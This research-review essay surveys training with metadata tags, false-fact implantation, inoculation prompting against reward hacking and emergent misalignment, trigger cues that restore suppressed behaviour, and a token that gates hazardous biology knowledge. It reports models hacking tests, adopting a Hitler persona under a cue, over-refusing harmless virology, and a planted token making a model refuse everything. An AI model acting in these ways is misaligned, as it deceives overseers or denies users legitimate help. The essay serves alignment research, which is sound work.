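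Web addresses can do the same job on real text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) began each document with a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org". CTRL had used web addresses to steer the output, but this paper aimed to speed up learning without requiring users to supply an address afterwards. Models trained only on documents with addresses did worse without them, so the last 10% of training steps used documents with no address. This cooldown continued with the same learning-rate schedule and optimizer state. Korbak and colleagues had instead left 1% of sentences untagged throughout training.

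Such preparation probably helps because a model without a label has to infer the source from the context, and it gets little practice at this if every training document starts with its source. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) examined this with artificial text from context-free grammars, which are sets of rules for building strings, so that the researchers could control what the metadata revealed about each string. They found a trade-off, as training with metadata made models worse at inferring a text's hidden properties from limited context. Users would presumably notice this most with short prompts, which contain few clues to the source.

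The labels also have to be specific. In *Beyond URLs* (2025), only fine-grained metadata, such as web addresses or finely graded quality scores, sped up pretraining. Coarse labels made no noticeable difference to speed, though they made a document's topic easier to read from the model's internal representations. Combining the address and the quality score helped early in training, but the final model was about as good as one trained without metadata. A tag that marks text only as good or bad is about as coarse as a label can be, so the lack of speedup from coarse labels fits Korbak and colleagues' results, in which tags changed the models' behaviour but brought no consistent gain in ability.

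### A marker for invented documents

Developers sometimes want a model to learn the content of its training documents without bringing it up where it isn't relevant. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. A language model wrote articles, textbook passages and other documents that took the fact for granted, and the team fine-tuned Llama on 40,000 of them. Trained on these documents alone, the model tended to mention the fact in answers to unrelated questions. The team prevented this by putting the marker DOCTAG before each synthetic document, excluding the marker from the loss, and adding 40,000 ordinary web documents.

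Suppose that half the training documents are synthetic and all about cakes, while the other half are web documents and hardly any are about cakes. Without a marker, a model that predicts topics accurately gives a new document a 50% probability of being about cakes. With the marker, that probability is close to 100% after DOCTAG and close to zero elsewhere. Masking also makes the model unlikely to write DOCTAG and start a cake document on its own.

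Models still acted on the false belief without the marker. They used the wrong temperature when they wrote code for a smart oven, and they usually defended their implanted facts through four turns of argument with another model. Only the most absurd facts, such as a false law of gravity, were much less robust. The marker therefore seems to have affected whether models brought up the subject more than whether they held the belief. This may be because DOCTAG has nothing to do with ovens, so at the start of training it doesn't help the model predict the temperature, and the model has to store the temperature in its parameters.

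*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a marker that does contain the answer. Each synthetic document followed a system prompt stating the false fact, and the loss covered only the document. The trained models believed facts in their prompts more firmly than the original model did, but gave up those beliefs more easily under pressure than models trained on synthetic documents without such a prompt. The comparison is uneven because training used 200 to 500 documents per fact with the prompt and 10,000 without it. Still, the result fits the idea that the parameters learn less when the prompt already supplies the information. Inoculation prompting relies on the same effect.

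### Requesting the unwanted behaviour

In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction to the training data that asks for behaviour they don't want, then remove the instruction when they use the model. Two teams tested this at about the same time, in papers with the same main title. In one of them, *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025; not the Tan behind self-improving pretraining) rewrote the answers to school mathematics questions in Spanish and in capital letters. GPT-4.1 learned both habits when fine-tuned on these answers. The team then repeated the fine-tuning with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish." In ordinary conversations without that prompt, the new model almost never used Spanish but still often wrote in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model wrote Spanish in normal type.

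Tan and colleagues explain this through surprise. Suppose GPT-4.1 gives a Spanish opening word a probability of 0.1% without the instruction and 95% with it. The loss on that word is 6.9 without the instruction and 0.05 with it. Training raises the word's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is its probability, so the push is about 20 times weaker with the instruction. The instruction doesn't make the capitals any less surprising, so the model still has to learn them. Inoculation prompting includes no examples of what to do without the instruction, whereas Lee and colleagues give their model such examples for the inoculation token.

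Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, applied the method to reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score without doing the task properly. They fine-tuned Qwen 2 7B on Python solutions that returned the output expected by the one test case in the prompt. To inoculate the model, they added one of four instructions to the prompt, such as a request for code that should "only work on the provided test case, and fail on all other inputs". They then removed the instruction and checked the model's code against the visible test and two hidden ones. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, all four instructions raised the share of correct solutions and lowered the share of hacks. With two of them, the model solved more problems than it had before training, although every training example was a hack. Wichers and colleagues suggest that it still learned to follow instructions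 and write valid code from these examples.

Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied models that had learned to hack rewards. Such training can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour also behaves badly in unrelated situations. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that in their study, inoculation prompting, such as telling the model that hacking is allowed, reduced this wider misalignment by 75 to 90% in tests without the prompt. It also reports that Anthropic has since started using the technique to train its Claude models.

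### Which results point to meaning?

If any constant text in the training prompts had the same effect, the wording of the instruction wouldn't matter. Tan and colleagues tested this on GPT-4.1 by fine-tuning it on insecure code, which normally causes emergent misalignment. They compared four system prompts:

| System prompt in training | Did it reduce the misalignment? |
|---|---|
| "You are a malicious, evil assistant." | Yes |
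| A statement that the model's code often has a subtle error | Yes |
| A similar statement about writing code, with no mention of errors | No |
| A meaningless trigger string | No |

All four prompts were equally constant, so a fixed pattern alone wasn't enough here. Wichers and colleagues likewise found that unrelated instructions, such as one to avoid the programming language C#, were much less effective against reward hacking than instructions to hack.

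Wichers and colleagues also measured how strongly each instruction produced the unwanted behaviour before training. In four settings, this correlated with how well the instruction worked as an inoculation, with coefficients between 0.57 and 0.90. Developers can therefore test many candidate instructions without a training run for each, then train with the most promising one.

The reward-hacking experiment with Qwen 2 is an exception. None of the inoculation instructions made the original model hack, probably because it had not learned to follow instructions, yet they worked when used in training. If an instruction worked only through its effect on the model's behavior before training, these should have failed. The model may instead have learned early in training to link the instruction with hacking, perhaps more easily because the words describe the hack.

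People also cannot reliably predict an instruction's effect by reading it. In a test on sycophancy (agreeing with the user's wrong answers), "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Prompts that mentioned malice worked better against misalignment from insecure code than prompts that mentioned only evil.

Tan and colleagues then used training to give two phrases new meanings. They first trained a Qwen model to write in capitals after "You are Alice." and in Spanish after "You are Bob." Next, they fine-tuned it on answers in capitalised Spanish, using one of the two phrases as the inoculation prompt. The Bob prompt worked about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish, but the Alice prompt had a weaker effect. After fine-tuning with it, the model's average log-probability for the desired answers, Spanish without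 capitals, stopped rising at about −5, a probability of 0.7%. An association learned beforehand can thus give an otherwise unrelated phrase the meaning that inoculation needs, though not reliably.

### The conditionalization objection

A model can also learn to show a behaviour only when some pattern from training is present, whatever the pattern means. Riché and Warncke, in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, argue that this explains part of inoculation's apparent success. Inoculation changes the prompt between training and testing, and that change alone can hide a behaviour. The model may then seem not to have learned the bad trait in general, when it has learned to show it only beside one particular sentence. A good trait can disappear for the same reason.

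They tested this in seven setups based on the two original papers. In some versions, they replaced the inoculation prompt with an irrelevant sentence, such as a fact about Venus or honey. In others, they replaced the single fixed inoculation prompt with many rephrasings, often thousands, so that no exact wording recurred throughout the data. If only the meaning mattered, the irrelevant sentence should do nothing and the rephrasings should work as well as the original. They rate the strength of their evidence as follows:

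| Setup | Irrelevant prompts suppress traits | Rephrasing brings traits back | Inoculation also suppresses the wanted trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of writing styles | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Spanish and capitals | No, the opposite | Strong | Strong |
| Bad medical advice | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Insecure code | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Reward hacking in chat | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
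| Python problems | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Toxic, persuasive replies | Moderate | Inconclusive | Moderate |

In the first setup, a fixed prompt against playful answers also stopped the model from learning to answer in French. Replacing that prompt with thousands of rephrasings restored most of the French and only a little of the playfulness. This result was unusually favourable. With insecure code, rephrasing removed the entire reduction in misalignment, and with reward hacking it removed most of it. Even switching between two bland system prompts, from Qwen's default in training to "You are a helpful assistant." in testing, lowered the measured misalignment from insecure code.

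Some inoculation prompts may also work by preventing almost all learning. If the prompt asks for exactly the answers in the training data and the model already complies, there is little loss left to reduce. The model then avoids the bad trait, but it also learns little of what the developer wanted to teach it with that data.

In a few of Riché and Warncke's experiments, irrelevant prompts matched a large part of inoculation's effect or even all of it, but a footnote adds that the share was usually much smaller. They think that when inoculation works well, it does so mainly by affecting the unwanted trait more than the others. On their account, the model quickly learns to show the bad trait in response to the prompt, which removes the need to learn it more generally. This would explain why the prompts worked on Qwen 2 without producing any hacking beforehand.

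Riché and Warncke acknowledge that their evidence has limits. Each data point comes from a single training run, and the models are weaker than GPT-4.1. The rephrasing test doesn't cleanly isolate association, because varied wording might also slow the learning of the useful link between the instruction and the bad trait. Rephrasing also leaves the special tokens that mark off a system prompt unchanged, and Riché and Warncke report that behaviour can become tied to those tokens too.

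### One equation for both effects

A simple model of inoculation by Wichers and colleagues helps to separate the two explanations:

change without the instruction = k · (level after training − level the instruction already produced)

Both levels in the brackets are measured with the instruction present, and the second reflects the instruction's meaning. The factor k is the share of the learned change that carries over when the instruction is removed, so conditionalization corresponds to a k below 1.

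Suppose a model hacks 5% of tasks at first and 95% after training under the prompt used in training. An instruction to hack already brings the rate to 75% before training, and an irrelevant sentence leaves it at 5%. Suppose also that the training data teach a useful skill, raising it from 20% to 90%, and that neither prompt affects this skill beforehand. Without the prompt, the final rates are:

| Prompt in training | Hacking, k = 1 | Hacking, k = 0.3 | Useful skill, k = 1 | Useful skill, k = 0.3 |
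|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to hack | 25% | 11% | 90% | 41% |
| Irrelevant sentence | 95% | 32% | 90% | 41% |

With k at 0.3, the irrelevant sentence looks like a fairly good inoculation if the test measures only hacking. But it also weakens the useful skill, so a fair test has to measure both.

Wichers and colleagues estimated k in a small experiment with GPT-4.1 mini and found it close to 1, falling a little for large effects. Riché and Warncke ran their own version of that experiment and found strong suppression by irrelevant prompts, which implies a much lower k. The amount of training may explain part of the difference. Wichers and colleagues trained on about 1,700 examples, while Riché and Warncke trained on about 10,000 and found that suppression grew with dataset size in this setup. The models and prompts also differed, so this explanation remains a guess. Wichers and colleagues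 also saw early signs in two of their settings that inoculation weakens with longer training, and they suggest that training overrides the model's first understanding of the prompt.

The useful skill doesn't always suffer as the equation predicts. A reader of the post was surprised that irrelevant prompts sometimes reduced misalignment more than the wanted trait, and reported similar results from related work. The reply was that the wanted trait in those setups is usually the behaviour in the training examples, while the misalignment is only a side effect of learning it. Changing the prompt may weaken side effects first. An irrelevant prompt could then look selective even though its meaning plays no part.

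Much of the debate is among the original authors. Riché and Warncke co-authored Tan and colleagues' paper, and Daniel Tan co-authored the study by Dubiński and colleagues, which also finds that inoculation can leave bad behaviour tied to a context. Wichers and colleagues had already argued that a mere change of prompt could not explain their results, because unrelated instructions did not work. That is a good answer for their coding experiment, but Riché and Warncke could not replicate the experiment well enough to test the argument.

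Another way to isolate meaning is to change what a behaviour means to the model without using a prompt. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes training on about 56,000 synthetic documents set in a world where people see reward hacking as helpful for AI safety. The documents did not stop reward hacking from causing wider misalignment, as they should have if its meaning were all that mattered. The new belief may have been too shallow, or inoculation may partly depend on having a prompt to remove.

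### When a similar context appears

A behaviour tied to a prompt can return when that prompt is used. Tan and colleagues found that their inoculated models still became misaligned under some system prompts. One of these prompts was about writing code, but the paper quotes it as "You write insecure code" in the introduction and "You write secure code" in the analysis. Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation made two of the six models they tested more likely to follow requests for the unwanted behaviour.

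Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 against insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt, then tested it with other system prompts. Even harmless ones, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", led to misaligned answers that neither the original model nor a model trained on secure code gave. In another test, the training data contained 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time when given the formatting instruction used in those examples. Training with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" brought this close to zero in most runs when the test had no system prompt, but restoring the prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%. The instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back in many cases, although it asks for the opposite.

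That last result suggests that the behaviour had become tied to the prompt's subject or wording more than to its instruction. But shared words don't seem to explain all of it. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared the model's internal activity under different prompts. Prompts brought back more of the suppressed behaviour when they put the model in a state closer to its state under the inoculation prompt, and this similarity predicted the effect better than comparisons of the text alone.

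A newly invented token doesn't avoid the problem. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) taught models a "quarantine" token and then included it in the system prompts for training on risky advice. The researchers asked the models for synonyms of the token and tested some of the resulting words in ordinary prompts. These were the misalignment rates on questions like those in training and on different ones:

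| Cue in the prompt | Similar questions | Different questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Sandbox | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Simulation | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Quarantine | 0.51 | 0.37 |

The token had acquired near-synonyms, so a user who could not type the token itself could still trigger the behaviour by using one of them. A symbol that never acquires near-synonyms might be safer in this respect, but it would also lack the meaning that makes inoculation selective.

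Two changes in training reduced the problem without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously false answers to trivia questions, with an inoculation prompt that asked for them. When they restored the prompt, 21.6% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if the training answers came from another model, compared with 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. In a similar test with DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate fell from 18.4% to 3.1% when the training data included the reasoning behind the false answers, but it also fell to 6.3% when that reasoning was stripped out. MacDiarmid and colleagues' models also learned from their own answers and reasoning, which may be part of why inoculation worked so well for them.

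Cues can form even when nobody adds a tag. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. None of the model's answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the user was bored on a fishing trip. A developer who chose an inoculation prompt can test similar wording before release, but to test for an accidental cue like this one, the developer would first have to guess that the trigger was fish.

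## Can a token keep hazardous knowledge in a model but out of its answers?

In Token Inoculation, Lee and colleagues apply the idea of inoculation prompting to knowledge. The model retains its knowledge of dangerous biology but mostly refuses to share it unless the provider adds a control token. Their main model's accuracy on a hazardous biology test fell from 79.2% to 17.9% without the token and returned to about 80% with it. But the model still refused about a quarter of harmless virology questions, and the method protects only models whose weights stay private.

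### Refusing and erasing

A vaccine developer and someone who wants to start an outbreak need much of the same knowledge, which is why people call it dual-use. Apart from filtering it out of the pretraining data, developers usually handle it in one of two ways.

Refusal training fine-tunes the model on hazardous questions paired with refusals. The knowledge stays in the weights, and the model may learn to refuse anything that sounds similar, such as a student's question about how viruses enter cells.

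Unlearning changes the weights so that the model can no longer produce the hazardous material. One method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), works on the activity h of a layer inside the model:

L = ‖h(hazardous text) − c · u‖² + α · ‖h(harmless text) − h₀(harmless text)‖²

The first term pushes the layer's activity on hazardous text towards a meaningless random direction u, with strength c. The second keeps its activity on harmless text close to h₀, the activity of the original model, and α balances the two. Negative preference optimization (NPO) instead uses only the rejected half of DPO, so it makes hazardous text less likely than it was in the original model without making a preferred answer more likely. Both methods can damage the model's knowledge of harmless virology, which shares many words and concepts with the hazardous text.

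### Stage one: marking the sentences

Lee and colleagues continue pretraining an instruction-following model on 15,000 documents. Of these, 10,000 are Wikipedia text, included to preserve general knowledge. The other 5,000 are biology papers from a collection that accompanies WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark used as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons. The benchmark's makers removed the most sensitive details before releasing it.

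Software gives each sentence in the biology papers a hazard score and puts the inoculation token before those above a threshold. To build the score, the researchers wrote two lists of keywords. One covers laboratory manipulation, with words such as "plasmid" and "clone", and the other covers clinical work, with words such as "patient" and "questionnaire". A small general-purpose language model turns sentences into vectors. With μ_M and μ_C for the average vectors of sentences that match each list, the hazard axis is

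a = (μ_M − μ_C) / ‖μ_M − μ_C‖

and the score of a sentence with vector e is the cosine of the angle between e and a. A sentence can therefore score high without containing any keyword, if its wording resembles that of the laboratory sentences.

The threshold in the main experiment was 0.15, which put the token before 40.5% of the sentences. A cosine of 0.15 is an angle of about 81 degrees, so a marked sentence may lean only slightly towards the laboratory end. An invented passage might look like this:

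> Forty patients joined the trial in March. [INO] We cloned the gene into a plasmid. Most patients reported a sore arm.

Training masks the token as a target, but the marked sentences themselves stay in the loss, so the model learns their content as usual.

### Stage two: the same question, answered and refused

The second stage is supervised fine-tuning on 9,589 examples:

- 2,000 multiple-choice questions about the hazardous material, each with the token and then the correct answer.
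- 500 of the same questions without the token, each with a refusal.
- 7,089 ordinary conversations, common-sense questions and grade-school science questions.

With q for a hazardous question and a for its answer, the first two parts train the model to lower

L = − log p(a | q, [INO]) − log p(refusal | q)

As in the first stage, the token itself is masked. A quarter of the hazardous questions appear in both forms, except in the experiments with Microsoft's Phi-4, where all 2,000 do. In the multiple-choice version, the "hazardous answer" is a letter from A to D, so fine-tuning teaches the model little new biology and mainly shows it when to answer.

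Without the token, the model should refuse hazardous questions and answer harmless ones. Lee and colleagues hope the model will distinguish the two kinds of question by the answer each requires, because it has learned those answers as well as the refusal.

### Results on the main model

The main model was Qwen2.5-14B, with 14 billion parameters. The researchers compared accuracy on WMDP's biology questions with accuracy on a weighted average of MMLU questions in biology, virology and subjects outside science and engineering. These are averages over three training runs, with the standard deviation of the last column after the ± sign:

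| Method | Hazardous biology | MMLU average | SU-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2% | 79.7% | – |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% | .831 ± .031 |
| RMU | 22.9% | 72.7% | .688 ± .005 |
| DPO | 37.5% | 44.9% | .537 ± .120 |
| NPO | 44.8% | 50.3% | .508 ± .204 |
| Refusal training | 1.9% | 47.9% | .421 ± .353 |

SU-F1 combines safety and utility. Safety is the share of the original accuracy on hazardous questions that has gone, and utility is the share of the original accuracy on virology that remains. For Token Inoculation, safety is 1 − 17.9/79.2, or 0.774, and utility is about 0.90. SU-F1 is their harmonic mean:

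SU-F1 = 2 · 0.774 · 0.90 / (0.774 + 0.90) ≈ 0.83

RMU comes close in both accuracy columns, so its lower SU-F1 must come mostly from virology. Its SU-F1 implies that it kept only about two thirds of its virology accuracy. This barely shows in the MMLU average because virology contributes just 166 questions.

The measure also favours methods that refuse. A model that has forgotten everything about a four-option question still guesses right 25% of the time, while a refusal scores zero. An unlearning method that erased all the hazardous knowledge and nothing else would therefore have a safety of 1 − 25/79.2, or 0.68, and an SU-F1 of 0.81, below Token Inoculation's 0.831.

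Refusal training used the same ordinary examples and refusals as Token Inoculation but left out the hazardous answers. The model was therefore shown only how to refuse advanced biology questions, not how to answer them, and the training cut its MMLU average by about 40%. A stronger baseline would also train on harmless virology questions with their answers, much as Jain and colleagues trained their refusal tokens on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Lee and colleagues used such examples themselves when they applied Token Inoculation to cybersecurity, adding 2,979 harmless security questions because the model otherwise tended to refuse them.

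In that experiment, Token Inoculation again kept more utility than the rival methods, across their various settings, at the same hazardous accuracy over the range it covered. The hazard score for cybersecurity was based on comparing practical, low-level text with conceptual or defensive text, and it marked 34.9% of the sentences in 849 documents.

### Answers in the model's own words

The researchers also removed the multiple-choice options and had the model write its own answers, which eliminates lucky guesses. A language model judged whether each answer was correct. Three language models checked the answers to hazardous questions for usable detail, such as procedures or quantities, and an answer counted as harmful if any of the three found such detail.

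| Method | Hazardous: correct | Hazardous: refused | Harmful detail | Virology: correct | Virology: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.7% | 0.5% | 45.0% | 34.3% | 0.0% |
| Token Inoculation | 5.3% | 87.9% | 6.9% | 29.5% | 30.1% |
| Refusal training | 2.0% | 94.7% | 3.5% | 21.7% | 48.2% |
| RMU | 8.4% | 0.4% | 13.8% | 24.7% | 0.0% |
| NPO | 2.5% | 0.0% | 16.9% | 5.4% | 0.0% |

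The unlearned models almost never refused. They mostly gave wrong answers, but a wrong answer can still contain accurate and dangerous detail. On 142 questions whose correct answers the judges considered usable, 38.7% of RMU's answers contained such detail, compared with 8.5% for Token Inoculation and 88.7% for the original model. These results are a good reason not to measure safety by accuracy alone. They also count slightly against Token Inoculation, which let through about twice as much harmful detail as refusal training.

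Token Inoculation had the highest SU-F1 here too, at .868, compared with .760 for refusal training and .759 for RMU. It refused 30% of the virology questions, but this barely lowered its score because the original model answered only a third of them correctly, so most of the refusals replaced answers that would have been wrong anyway. The comparison is somewhat uneven because Lee and colleagues retrained Token Inoculation and refusal training for open-ended answers but did not retrain the unlearned models. They also ran each method only once.

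### Four more models

| Model | Hazardous biology, before and after | MMLU average, before and after | SU-F1 | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 79.2% → 17.9% | 79.7% → 74.2% | .831 | RMU, .688 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.8% → 26.4% | 75.8% → 71.0% | .722 | RMU, .626 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 64.6% → 17.4% | 63.9% → 49.8% | .725 | RMU, .662 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 71.8% → 30.2% | 71.9% → 56.2% | .639 | Refusal training, .483 |
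| Phi-4-14B | 75.8% → 22.1% | 73.2% → 74.1% | .794 | Refusal training, .761 |

Token Inoculation ranked first on all five models, but its results varied more than the abstract suggests. According to the abstract, the method holds hazardous accuracy "near 18%" across these models while keeping 93% of MMLU performance. Only the largest Qwen model fits both numbers. The smallest Qwen model reached 17.4% but kept just 78% of its MMLU score. Llama also kept 78%, but it answered 30.2% of the hazardous questions correctly.

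The lead over the best rival is also uncertain in some cases. On Phi-4, the lead is .033, while the standard deviation of refusal training is .156. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, that standard deviation is .353, which means the best and worst runs were at least 0.6 apart. The way the team chose settings may be part of the reason. They tried several settings for each method and kept the one with the highest SU-F1, then ran it with three seeds. When results vary this much, the best of several tries is partly luck, and repeat runs tend to score lower.

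Some scores also differ between the paper's main table and an appendix. Refusal training on the largest Qwen model has an SU-F1 of .421 in the main table and .642 in the appendix. With the higher score, it is still well behind Token Inoculation, but the gap is much smaller. Token Inoculation on the smallest Qwen model has .725 in the main table and .563 in the appendix. If the lower number is right, both RMU and refusal training did better than Token Inoculation at that size. These discrepancies don't affect the main comparison, on the largest Qwen model, where Token Inoculation scored .831 and RMU .688, and both varied little between runs.

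### What did the marking add?

To separate the effects of the two stages, the researchers ran the fine-tuning on a model whose pretraining text had no marks. That model reached an SU-F1 of .701, about the same as RMU. The full method reached .831, so marking the pretraining text added .13.

The amount of marking mattered too:

| Threshold | Sentences marked | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 25% | More hazardous questions answered |
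| 0.15 | 40.5% | Best multiple-choice result |
| 0.05 | 64.5% | Best open-ended result |
| −0.10 | 86% | Fewer virology questions answered correctly |

All 2,000 fine-tuning questions for the multiple-choice version scored at least 0.15, and 99.9% of those for the open-ended version scored at least 0.05. So in both cases the best threshold roughly matched the hazard level of the questions. The open-ended curve was flatter. Lee and colleagues suggest that marking matters less when the answers are sentences rather than letters, since sentences convey more about the subject.

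They also present the unmarked model as a control for Riché and Warncke's objection that any fixed pattern can become tied to whatever a model learns alongside it. The comparison does show that the token gains something from the first stage, but a stricter control would put the token before a random 40.5% of the sentences. If that worked equally well, the hazard score would be unnecessary.

Measurements of the model's internal activity also support this. An earlier version of the paper compared the model's activity with and without the token. The token changed the activity 18% more on hazardous questions than on MMLU questions, compared with only 6% more when the pretraining text had no marks. The researchers also used the logit lens, which feeds a middle layer's activity into the output layer to see which words it favours. They report that the token led to words about the hazardous subject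 only where marking had linked it to that subject. This is evidence that the model associates the token with a topic, but it doesn't show whether that topic is danger or just laboratory biology.

The paper's claim that the token means nothing before this training holds for Qwen, but not for Llama or Phi-4. On Qwen, the token's vector started as the average of 14 existing special tokens. According to the earlier version, the same starting point failed to link the token to the subject on Llama. For both Llama and Phi-4, the team instead started from the average of eight biology words, including "virus" and "infection", which gave the token a relevant meaning before training.

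### Does knowing the answer make refusals more precise?

Lee and colleagues' main claim about the mechanism is that a model refuses more selectively when it knows what it is refusing. They define refusal selectivity as

selectivity = 1 − (refusal rate on harmless questions / refusal rate on hazardous questions)

The score is 0 if the model refuses hazardous and harmless questions equally often and 1 if it refuses only hazardous ones. In the open-ended test, with virology as the harmless subject, Token Inoculation scores 0.66 and refusal training scores 0.49.

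The first evidence comes from the model's activity just before it answers, which the researchers reduced to two dimensions. The main dimension ran from typical virology questions to typical hazardous ones. The two groups overlapped heavily, with 43% of the virology questions inside the region that held 90% of the hazardous ones. After refusal training, the model refused 97 of the 166 virology questions, and a question's position along the main dimension largely determined whether it refused. With Token Inoculation, it refused 33. Even among the virology questions closest to the hazardous end, it refused only about a third, while it refused up to 100% of the hazardous questions at the same position. The model evidently used information other than this position to tell the two groups apart.

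The second piece of evidence is a randomised experiment. Starting from one marked model, the researchers varied the share of correct answers among the 2,000 answers under the token, in five steps from 30% to 100%, and kept everything else the same. They then measured how many hazardous questions each finished model answered correctly with the token, and how selectively it refused without the token. Across 24 runs, the two measures tended to rise together. Their rank correlation was ρ = 0.54, a clear but loose relationship on a scale where 0 means two orderings are unrelated and 1 means they agree perfectly. With longer written answers, ρ was 0.68 over 15 runs.

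The researchers randomly assigned the share of correct answers, but both of these correlations use the accuracy that each model ended up with, so they are weaker evidence of causation than they first appear. A run that happened to train well could score high on both measures without one causing the other. The correlation with the assigned share is the cleaner test, and in the experiment with longer answers it was weaker, at 0.52 (p = 0.045).

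The experiment also may not have changed what the models knew. With four options, 30% correct is barely better than chance, so those models were learning to write nearly arbitrary letters after the token. They may have kept their knowledge and learned not to use it there. Inconsistent answers could have made refusals less selective by blurring the contrast between answering and refusing, even if the models' knowledge stayed the same.

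Still, the claim fits Rathi and Radford's finding that models without medical training were poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. The distinction between harmless and hazardous virology is similarly fine, and a model plausibly needs knowledge of the subject to draw it.

### What the hazard score marks

The score measures how much a sentence sounds like laboratory work, which is a poor measure of danger. Lee and colleagues print a complete marked document, a case report about treating multiple sclerosis with a patient's own immune cells. At the threshold of 0.15, software put the token before these sentences, among others:

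- a description of the engineered virus used to prepare the immune cells
- an explanation that the treatment may have worked by killing infected cells
- a disclosure that two of the researchers hold a patent

The marked sentences, described as hazardous in the paper's caption, are ordinary immunology and a legal formality. In another example, the marked sentence lists the types of immune cell that control a common virus. The method marks about 40% of the sentences in a collection that contains papers like these, so the token presumably covers a lot of harmless science. Missing a dangerous sentence could be a more serious error. A dangerous sentence that reads like a clinical report would get a low score, and the model would learn it without the token.

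Lee and colleagues accept that their score is a rough heuristic and that a better one would help. They also point out that what counts as hazardous differs between services, and that changing the definition currently means repeating the marking and training.

The inaccurate marks may partly explain why the finished model refuses so often. In the serving tests, it refused 25.9% of virology questions and 20.4% of MMLU biology questions, but only 0.1% of questions outside science.

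### Who can supply the token?

A provider that keeps the weights private can add the token for approved users, such as a vaccine laboratory, in a place that other users can't write to. With the token, Qwen answered 80.4% of the hazardous questions and refused none. It answered virology questions exactly as accurately as the original model. Over-refusal therefore affects people whom the provider hasn't approved.

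Typing the token into a question didn't unlock anything. In fact, the models refused more often. These are the refusal rates for hazardous questions, with those for virology in brackets:

| Model | Ordinary use | User types the token | Typed, but the tokenizer lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.0% (25.9%) | 88.8% (38.0%) | 97.3% (77.7%) |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 78.1% (24.7%) | 99.9% (100%) | 100% (100%) |
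| Phi-4-14B | 85.0% (15.7%) | 94.9% (45.2%) | 90.3% (26.5%) |

The token presumably has to appear in the same place as in training, directly before the answer. A provider that lets users write the start of an answer would have to remove the token from what they write.

The extra refusals are good for safety, but typing the token also made Llama refuse 99.2% of questions outside science. Someone could perhaps hide the token's name in a web page and make a model that reads the page refuse everything its user asks. Removing the token from the tokenizer only partly solves this, since Llama then still refused 21.8% of those general questions.

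These tests cover only the token itself, not prompts designed to get around refusals, like those that defeated many of the reset models. Token Inoculation makes a successful attack of that kind more dangerous, because the model may then give accurate answers, whereas an unlearned model would give mostly wrong ones.

The claim does not cover models whose weights have been released. Someone who runs the model on their own computer controls its tokenizer and input, so they can supply the token as easily as the provider can. Lee and colleagues say an open release would also need defences that act on the weights.

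### Related work since July

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of Token Inoculation. The closest experiments use tokens to control bad behaviour, which may not work the same way as controlling knowledge.

The quarantine token in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* also got its meaning before fine-tuning, from 300 million tokens of documents about AI systems misbehaving in "quarantine" mode. After the training on risky advice, a 120-billion-parameter model gave risky advice outside that mode 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model without this preparation. A model that saw the same system prompts without the earlier documents didn't improve, which supports Lee and colleagues' view that a new token needs meaning first. But the benefit was not reliable in models with 30 and 550 billion parameters, and ordinary inoculation prompting worked at least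 as well.

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) includes a pilot that combined a reserved token with an inoculation prompt. The unwanted trait scored 74.4 when both were present and at most 17.3 in the conditions without the token. With the token and a standard helpful-assistant prompt, the trait scored 20.0, so the token had little effect by itself. The pilot covers one setup and one training run.

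A provider that never needs to unlock the behaviour can delete the token. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) train a new token to represent an unwanted trait while the rest of the model stays frozen. They then fine-tune the model on bad examples with the token as the system prompt, and remove the token's vectors before release. A Qwen model fine-tuned with an ordinary English prompt instead gave misaligned answers 32% of the time when a user later typed that prompt. The same typed prompt produced misaligned answers only 0.1% of the time when the model had been fine-tuned with the token, which was then deleted. The method didn't work for sycophancy or harassment.

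One of their controls is relevant to Token Inoculation. When they skipped the step that gives the token its meaning and initialized it as a copy of the word "thing", users could bring the trait back by typing something that looked like the token. Whether a user can trigger a hidden token therefore depends on how developers create it. Lee and colleagues tested the token's exact name, and it would be useful to know how their models respond to text that resembles it.

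Africa and Holmes conclude that their method hides the behaviour without deleting it. When they gave an attacker the weights, an automated search for prompts brought the behaviour back in two of three models, even though the token no longer existed. Anyone with a model's released weights may therefore be able to recover a hidden ability without the token meant to unlock it.

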